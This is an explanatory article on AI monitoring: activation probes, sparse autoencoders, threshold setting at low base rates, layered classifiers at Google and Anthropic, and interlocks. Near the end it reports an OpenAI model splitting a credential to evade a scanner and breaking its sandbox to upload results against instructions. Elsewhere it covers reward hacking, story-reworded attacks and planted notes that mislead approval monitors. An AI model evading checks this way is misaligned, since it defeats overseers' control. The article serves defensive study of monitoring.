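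*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The method depends on this text containing no triggers, because otherwise the reference model could learn the hidden behaviour too. If the two models' activations differ sharply on a later prompt, the suspect model may be doing something that ordinary text never showed.

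Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of activation readings and scoring rules on models with deliberately odd behaviour. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

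### How to build a probe

Someone who knows what to look for can train a probe on labelled examples instead of searching for anything unusual. The developer collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. A linear probe then multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

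score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model's own weights, to reduce a penalty. The penalty is −ln(score) for a text with the property and −ln(1 − score) for a text without it. For a text with the property, the penalty is 0.05 if the score is 0.95 and 2.1 if the score is 0.12. After a mistake like the second, training shifts w slightly in the direction of that text's activations, which raises the score of similar texts.

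Suppose a layer has only three activations, and training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A text of four tokens then gives:

| Token | Activations h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (2.0, 0.2, 0.4) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | (0.1, 1.4, 0.4) | −2 | 0.12 |

The developer has to turn four scores into one. The maximum is 0.95, and the last token's score is 0.12. Averaging the activations before scoring gives (0.7, 0.65, 0.5) and a score of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.8, only the maximum would raise a flag.

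The average works badly when the relevant passage is short. If 96 more tokens follow, each with w·h + b = −1, the score of the average falls from 0.50 to 0.28, while the maximum stays at 0.95. But the maximum has the same weakness as a range monitor, because an error on any one token of a harmless 4,096-token text can cause a false alarm. The last token is a good choice only if its activation contains the relevant information from the rest of the text.

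As a compromise, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, kept a running score that averages the current token's score with the previous running score, and used its highest value. In the example, the running score peaks at 0.54. If the third token had also scored 0.95, it would have reached 0.75, so the probe responds more strongly to a suspicious passage than to one suspicious word.

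A probe on a layer with 5,000 activations takes about 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate language model with 70 billion weights takes about 70 billion. Probes take so little compute that providers can run them on all their traffic, as OpenAI does with its agents.

### Probes compared with other monitors

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent situations and write realistic requests for each. They removed ambiguous examples and those that could be classified simply by how often each word appeared, because a probe might otherwise learn only that the word "trivial" signals low stakes.

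The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways of combining activations across tokens and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests that involve tools. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did best on the development data, and a simple average came close. Using only the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

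The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of monitors built from medium-sized language models, which needed about a million times as much computation. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe's recall was 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false flag directly affects a user.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of text being monitored markedly improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language-model monitor. GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, so the probes may have learned its criteria for high stakes, but people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

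Cunningham and colleagues looked for a narrower category of prompts, those seeking instructions for biological weapons, often in disguised form. Anthropic had already trained separate classifiers for such prompts, but they were expensive to run. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The researchers trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They tested the probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 written by people trying to get past an earlier classifier.

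The probe with the running score did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A probe on the average activations did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which was 0.6% of the main model's size, because averaging over a long prompt can hide a few dangerous words. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked better than any probe and slightly better than a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

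Probes also worked well as the first stage of a two-stage review. The cost per harmless prompt is C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second stage costs as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's cost. In the study, this approach cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without significantly worse detection. The study's cost figures for the probes are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

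The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the people who wrote the 2,500 prompts were attacking a different classifier and did not know about the probes. Someone who knew might look for a prompt that gets a low probe score, and in a staged review that prompt would never reach the stronger monitor.

Another simple option is to ask the model a question about the text. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) gave an earlier version of GPT-4o a passage, asked a yes-or-no question such as whether it contained harassment, and compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No". They tested this on harassment, violence, sentiment in film reviews and wrong answers to factual questions. This method needs no labelled examples, but the model has to process the passage again.

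Asking the model did about as well as or better than an ordinary probe when there were few labelled examples, though probes could do better with enough of them. Tillman and Mossing got the best results from small training sets by asking the question and then running a probe on the activations at the last token, where the model was about to answer.

These comparisons probably understate how well asking the model can work, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording their questions and did not let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation, anecdotally matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

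Asking the model and probing it seem to find much the same things. When Tillman and Mossing combined the model's answer with the probe's score, the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. McKenzie and colleagues did get better results by combining probes with other, smaller language models. Using a separately trained 8-billion-weight model on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on all of them. But combining the probe with answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the model the probe was reading, did not improve peak performance. Llama-3.3-70B was also their strongest monitor, so there may have been little room for improvement.

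### Sparse autoencoders and persona vectors

A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to convert the activations into a longer list in which most entries are zero and each remaining entry has a recognisable subject. Its encoder produces the list, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the original activations from it. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations and needs no labels.

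For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder's list has three entries, for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If the autoencoder may use only one entry at a time, it can represent the activations (2, 2) by setting the third entry to about 2.8. Someone who reads many texts in which that entry is high might find that they all concern, say, legal threats.

Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o. It had about 512,000 entries, at most 64 of which were active for each token during training. Training used 136 billion tokens of text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. For each task, they took each entry's highest value over the passage, picked the 1,000 entries that differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on those. With plenty of examples labelled for harassment, a probe on as few as ten entries gave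 competitive results.

Taking the maximum helped with these entries but not with raw activations. An entry for a subject is near zero until the subject comes up, so a high value suggests that the subject is present, whereas a high raw activation can have many causes.

The autoencoder probes generally beat ordinary ones on texts like those in the training set, but in two of four tests they generalized less well to other kinds of text. Autoencoder probes trained on English passages, for example, did relatively poorly on other languages. The entries are easier for people to inspect, but this does not make alarms based on them more reliable.

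Persona vectors are a simpler way to get a readable signal. Researchers working with Anthropic published the method in 2025 for traits such as flattery and malice. They asked a model the same questions under two opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be frank. The persona vector for flattery is the average activation over the flattering answers minus the average over the frank ones.

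Suppose the average activations are (1.2, 0.3, 0.8) for flattering answers and (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) for frank ones. The persona vector is the difference, (1.0, −0.2, 0). To measure a new answer, an operator multiplies each of its activations by the matching entry in the vector, adds up the products and divides by the vector's length, which is 1.02. The flattering average scores 1.12 and the frank one 0.10. An answer with activations (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.80, which is closer to the flattering average. An operator could plot this score over weeks to look for a gradual change in how flattering the model's answers are.

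The subtraction captures everything that differed between the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, the vector may partly measure length and punctuation.

### What the model leaves unsaid

Supporters of probes hope to detect things that a model does not write down, such as an intention to cheat or an awareness that its answer is wrong. Sceptics reply that a probe may only have learned which words tend to appear in the labelled examples. Gao showed that a perfect reader of the input would learn nothing new from the activations, but they may still contain something that real monitors miss.

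The clearest evidence for the sceptics comes from sentences that McKenzie and colleagues wrote by hand to test their probe. It gave a high-stakes score to a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and the score dropped when they removed the word "emergency". The probe also missed prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering", and its score fell when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a travel plan. The probe evidently still relied on individual words, even though the researchers had removed the examples that word counts could classify.

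McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. Their main results can't settle this, because the stakes of a conversation are usually visible in the text. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on the same examples and given only the text, did at least as well as the probes. The results for the biological weapons probes can't settle it either, because the dangerous request was in the prompt.

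Wrong answers to factual questions are a better test, because a false date looks just like a correct one. Every kind of probe that Tillman and Mossing tried was substantially better at detecting wrong answers than asking the model to judge its own answers. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's errors that is missing from those judgments.

However, the probe may simply have recognised the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, such as those about obscure people, without detecting any uncertainty about the particular answer. Tillman and Mossing had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, so the correct label depended only on the question. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions would show how well the question alone predicts the label, but the study did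 not include one.

Tillman and Mossing give another reason to use probes. A model that had learned to deceive might hide its deception when asked about its own output, and the question could even trigger this. Using an ordinary probe avoids that trigger because it doesn't require asking the model anything. Tillman and Mossing see no sign of this problem in their own results and call for tests on models with a strong incentive to deceive.

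The boldest claim is about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It counted cases in which a model worked out that it was being tested, reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory, so these figures cover much more than sabotage or break-ins.

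Goodfire looked for a direction in the activations using the method for persona vectors, subtracting averages over simple synthetic examples of code. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. The code examples contained nothing like these passages, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a programming habit.

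But in both passages the model was only reading about cheating. The same signal might appear when an honest agent repairs a faulty scoring program, or when it considers a shortcut and rejects it. The signal would have to distinguish such cases from real reward hacking to support the title's claim that a model "knows" it is cheating.

Goodfire says its probes also catch reward hacking that a language model misses when it reads the chain of thought, and that they work on data unlike their training examples. The first result, if it holds, would be the most direct evidence that activations contain information the written reasoning does not. The strength of that evidence would depend on how good the language model was as a monitor and on who decided which runs were reward hacking. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals and ran these tests itself, so a laboratory would have reason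 to repeat them on its own agents before basing an alarm on such a probe.

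## Setting thresholds when the thing sought is rare

A probe with a lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. When harmful cases are very rare, nearly all flags are false, even at a threshold that looks strict.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, each a user's message and the model's answer, and 100 of them are harmful.

### Choosing a threshold

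A developer can set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate in advance. The developer runs the probe on harmless exchanges that were not used to train it and sorts the scores. With 100,000 such exchanges and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score. The developer then measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful examples.

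Setting the threshold this way takes many harmless exchanges. With 100,000 of them, the true false-positive rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 1,000, the threshold would be the highest score, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.0025% to 0.37%. For the example service, that is between 250 and 37,000 false flags a day.

The harmless exchanges also have to resemble live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, both refused a smaller share than that, and one refused almost twice as much as the other (0.073% of queries compared with 0.038%).

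Another way to set a threshold is to weight each kind of error by how serious it is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false flags on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless questions about computer security, where the researchers considered an occasional mistake acceptable.

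These weights apply to rates, so what they imply for individual cases depends on the base rate. In the example service, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate adds 100,000 false flags a day, and a ten-point drop in recall adds 10 missed exchanges. With weights of 50 and 5, these two changes count equally, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false flags.

The DeepMind researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5. With a weight of 1, the probe design they later selected flagged 0.21% of short ordinary requests and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. The change also reversed the ranking of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classified the same prompts. The probe's combined error was lower than Gemini's under the early weights (0.88% against 1.32%) but higher under the final weights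 (2.64% against 2.04%).

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the probe in the example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Here π is 0.00001, so the precision is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.001), or about 0.9%. Someone who opened the flags in random order would read about 112 for each harmful one.

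Better recall hardly improves precision. A probe that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 8%. For half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false flags per million harmless exchanges.

Security researchers met the same problem in programs that detect computer intrusions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit how well such programs work, whereas people had thought missed intrusions were the limit. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson added that the false-alarm rate these programs need may in some cases be unattainable.

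### Adding a second monitor

A costlier second monitor, such as a large language model, can check the flags, which are only about one exchange in a thousand.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any monitoring, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 99,999. A flag from the probe multiplies these odds by R/F = 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which brings them to about 1 to 111. If the second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on the flagged exchanges, its flag multiplies the odds by another 90, which brings them to 81 to 100.

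After the second monitor, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless exchanges remain, and precision has risen from 0.9% to 45%. People have to review 181 flags a day, or about 7.5 an hour, which is within a plant operator's maximum of about 12. Recall falls to 81%, because the probe misses 10 harmful exchanges and the second monitor wrongly clears 9 more.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. But many of the harmless exchanges that the probe flags may be questions from chemistry students or security engineers, which can easily mislead the second monitor too. If the second monitor's false-positive rate is 1% on ordinary traffic but 20% on the harmless exchanges that the probe flags, about 2,000 of them remain along with the 81 harmful ones. Precision is then 4%, and people have to review 87 flags an hour.

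Shared misses are harder to notice. Running the second monitor on all traffic would catch nine of the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed if the monitors' misses are independent, but none if both monitors miss the same exchanges. The operator would see no sign of this overlap in the flags. The second monitor would confirm all 90 of the probe's correct flags, so the chain would look better than it does with independent errors.

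### Probes for very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's probes for detecting prompts that request help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming. The probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers trained them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as a question with several codebases attached, and earlier types of probe failed on these long prompts.

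On long prompts, even an attention probe's learned weights cannot prevent the dilution that affects a plain average. Suppose the probe gives each of 10 relevant tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The relevant tokens then have 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1% in a prompt of 900,000.

The DeepMind researchers tried MultiMax, which uses the highest token score instead of an average. It does this separately for several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the results. This avoids the dilution, but a single token can easily cause a false flag, and MultiMax flagged many harmless long prompts.

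The design they selected is a compromise between taking the average score and taking the maximum. It moves a 10-token window along the prompt, calculates a weighted average inside the window, and keeps the highest result. With equal weights, one token scoring 5 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.4, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 2 give an average of 2. McKenzie and colleagues had already used such windows, and the new design adds an attention probe's learned weights.

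| Monitor | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running score | 13.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
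| Attention probe with windows (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The combined error also covers multi-turn conversations, harmless security questions and disguised attacks. The paper states that one variant of the probe outperformed every language model, but Flash has the lowest combined error in the main results. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

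Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers also searched through about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The search produced a design that uses maxima, much like MultiMax, and has a combined error of 2.53%.

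The false-positive rates for long prompts come from only 812 harmless examples. The attention probe flagged none of them, but a probe with a true rate of 0.3% would also flag none about 9% of the time. The rates for short prompts are more reliable because they come from about 33,000 examples. If the selected probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% applied to all traffic in the example service, it would raise 70,000 false flags a day, so the service could not rely on that probe alone.

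### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

The DeepMind researchers therefore combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to Flash to classify.

The search for the best pair of thresholds starts with a system that sends every prompt to Flash. The probe then takes over the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, where it is most confident. Each step extends the probe's share at whichever end adds less error per Flash call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

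The combination had a lower combined error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars of most settings overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. They do not solve the problem of deliberate evasion. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had reworded as part of a story, and Flash missed 21%.

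### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic has safeguards to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A classifier that sees only the answer can lack context it needs. "Keep it at 60 degrees for two hours" may be about a piece of beef or a dangerous chemical, depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It used 50% more compute than the old pair because it used a larger model to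 read the answers.

They then added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier used 33% of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything, and the larger one used another 10%, so screening accounted for 77% of the total. To save much more compute, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on Claude's activations.

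The probe reads all of the model's layers, and in tests, using fewer always gave worse results. It also smooths its scores so that one odd token cannot cause a refusal. During training, it averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens; much shorter and much longer windows worked worse. In use, it keeps a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

The training labels cause another difficulty because each applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful later. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. The probe can then score the beginning low without penalty, while a confident false flag anywhere in a harmless exchange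 incurs a large penalty.

When the running score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the exchange. The system combines the two results as

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where each z is a raw score before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the probe gives 2 and the final threshold is 0. If the classifier gives −3, the total is −0.25 and the answer continues. If it gives −1, the total is 0.65 and the system refuses.

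Averaging helps only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how monitors ranked a collection of attempted attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two classifiers of different sizes did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is some evidence that the probe and the Haiku classifier miss different attacks, but the comparison included no harmless traffic, so it doesn't show whether they wrongly flag the same requests. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, so a low average false-flag rate may hide a much higher one for chemists and biologists.

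### What the newer system costs

Anthropic tested the complete system in a shadow deployment, scoring a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 without acting on it. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for weaknesses. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

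| System | Compute relative to the older pair | Serious weaknesses found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

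The clearest gain in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is the saving in compute, with the new system adding about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The paper also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, measured against the 0.38% rate from 2025. The drop is 32% when measured against the older design as Anthropic rebuilt it for this study, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

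The gain in security is less certain, because serious weaknesses are rare too. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rules and rewards for the testers also changed between systems. The final system is probably safer than the older pair, but one discovery is too few to estimate by how much.

A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day in the example service. Even if these included all 100 harmful exchanges, 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake means that one user doesn't get one answer, but if each refusal were an alarm instead, there would be about 208 alarms an hour.

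### Two designs compared

| | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Text monitored | Prompts | Prompts and answers |
| Layers the probe reads | One | All |
| Smoothing | Weighted average over 10 tokens | Average over 16 tokens in training, running average in use |
| Scores that lead to further review | Those between two thresholds | All those above one threshold |
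| Who decides after further review | The language model | Probe and classifier together |
| Share sent on | 3% or 8% | 5.5% |

Google and Anthropic both use a probe that takes little compute for every case and a language model for a few percent of cases, and both found that scores need averaging over a short stretch of text. Their systems differ most in how they handle high scores. Google's system flags a prompt with a very high score immediately, which saves a call to the language model but leaves no check on the probe when it is confidently wrong. In Anthropic's system, a probe can't cause a refusal without the classifier's score.

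The published figures can't show which system is better, because Google measured its combined error on test sets that its researchers filled with difficult cases, while Anthropic measured its refusal rate on live traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The same probe would probably also raise more false flags in Google's domain, since legitimate users ask for things that look like cyberattacks far more often than for things that look like nuclear weapons.

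### Estimating what the monitors missed

In the example, reviewers who open the flags find 81 harmful exchanges a day. They would also find 81 if the service received 1,000 a day and the monitors missed 919.

Test attacks give a rough estimate of recall, but the estimate depends on which attacks are chosen. The selected probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* caught 98% of one collection of disguised attacks and 58% of another. The operator has to examine unflagged exchanges to learn how a threshold performs on live traffic.

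The simplest method is to review a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. In the example, the probe leaves about 9,990,000 exchanges unflagged each day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence p is below 0.03%. But 0.03% of the unflagged traffic is about 3,000 exchanges, so the reviewers have shown only that the probe's recall is above roughly 3%.

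To show that the probe misses fewer than 100 harmful exchanges a day, reviewers would have to read 300,000 exchanges without finding a harmful one. At 30 seconds each, this would take 2,500 hours.

Automated review makes larger samples possible. A random 5% of the unflagged traffic, the share that OpenAI uses for its agents, is about 500,000 exchanges a day and contains half a missed exchange on average. Over 30 days, a perfect reviewer would find about 15. Chance alone could move that count between about 8 and 25 from month to month, so the estimate of recall would still be uncertain by several percentage points. A real reviewer would also face the base-rate problem, because with a false-positive rate of 1% it would flag 5,000 harmless exchanges a day. People would have to read those to find one missed exchange every two days on average.

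The probe's scores can direct the reviewers to better places. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for online comments. A classifier sorts the comments into groups by score, people label a random sample from each group, and the estimated number of violations is

M = Σ N × k / n

where, for each group, N is its size, n the number of comments that people read and k the number of violations among them. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgments.

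Suppose 8 of each day's 10 missed exchanges are among the 100,000 with scores just below the threshold. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these every day, they will find 24 missed exchanges a month on average. Since they read one in ten, 24 finds give an estimate of 240 for the whole group, with a standard error of about 49. If they instead drew the 10,000 from all unflagged traffic, they would find an average of 0.3 a month.

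*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines such groups with importance sampling, in which reviewers pick the cases that look most likely to be errors more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. Ideally they would pick only errors, but they would have to know beforehand which cases those were.

Sampling also helps when there are too many flags to read. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) covers the case of several tiers of reviewers, each examining a random sample of what the previous tier passed on. If reviewers can read only a random 50 of the 181 daily flags in the example and find 22 harmful exchanges, they can estimate the total among the flags as 22 × 181 / 50, or about 80.

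These methods reveal little about the other two missed exchanges, which are among 9.9 million with low scores. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those a day would need about 500 days on average to find a missed one.

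## Interlocks: when a signal stops or changes the model

A flag can also trigger software to end an answer partway through, hold back a tool call, pause an agent's session, or change the model's activations while it runs.

### Ending an answer while the model writes it

Most chat services display an answer as the model writes it. A classifier that judges only finished answers either delays every answer or lets the user read harmful text before the classifier has checked it. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a streaming classifier that rescores the answer after every token. The classifier is a language model with an added output that estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If any score passes a set threshold, the service stops the answer.

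Anthropic's researchers trained this classifier on the highest score so far instead of on each token's score separately, and found that this worked better. If the threshold is 0.6 and three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer stops at the second token, so the low third score makes no difference. Training on the highest score penalises that 0.7 heavily if the answer was harmless.

The stop has to come within a token or two. During Anthropic's tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, or about 2.6 seconds of text at 20 milliseconds per token. As a result, one participant seemed to have found a general way past the safeguards. The classifier had worked, but the mechanism that should have stopped the answer had failed. Industrial plants test an interlock's valves as well as its sensors to catch this kind of failure.

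After a false trip, the user loses the rest of one answer and can rephrase the question.

Anthropic has not published its classifier's weights, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a streaming classifier with public weights and lists another, Qwen3Guard-Stream. Training both classifiers required examples that show where an answer turns harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers generated continuations from each point in a harmful answer and had another model judge them. HaloGuard 2.0's developers created synthetic answers in which the harm starts at a known point.

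### Holding a tool call for approval

An agent can delete a database with a single tool call, so many operators put a gate between the model and its tools. In the simplest version, software blocks forbidden actions and prompts the user about sensitive ones. Other gates use language models to judge actions.

The tool does not run until the gate approves, so it can't cause harm during the check, whether that takes seconds or hours. However, the user has to wait, and a false trip blocks legitimate work.

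An attacker may cause false trips. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested language models that check payments proposed by an agent. Each monitor read the agent's written justification and compared the payment with one source: the invoice email, the company's record of the supplier or the supplier's website. Small models blocked correct payments when the justification contained a planted note telling them not to pay. Hiding the justification from them brought the rate of wrongly blocked payments to within 5 percentage points of the rate without an attack.

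Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the planted notes. But Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence looked tampered with, while Astra refused none. The payments and suppliers were fictional, so these rates may differ in a real accounts department.

### Pausing a session

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation server. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never checked the whole credential.

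In another case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it from outside systems, then submitted the results on GitHub.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the trajectory, meaning everything the model has done so far in the session. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a security boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let the session continue if the monitor was wrong.

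A false trip causes little delay if the user is at the keyboard. If it pauses the session at 11 p.m. and the user returns at 8 a.m., the work is delayed by nine hours.

The monitor has to act before the harmful step, and the time available varies widely. It would have had an hour to notice the search for a weakness in the sandbox, but the upload needed only one command. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with the new safeguards, the safeguards missed a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out before running.

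OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. It gives no recall or false-positive rate. The set of incidents was small, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI designed the first version to be conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less.

### Clamping activations

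An interlock can also change the model's computation without stopping it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed activation capping, which keeps a model close to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They tested it on models with public weights and left its use in commercial services as an open problem.

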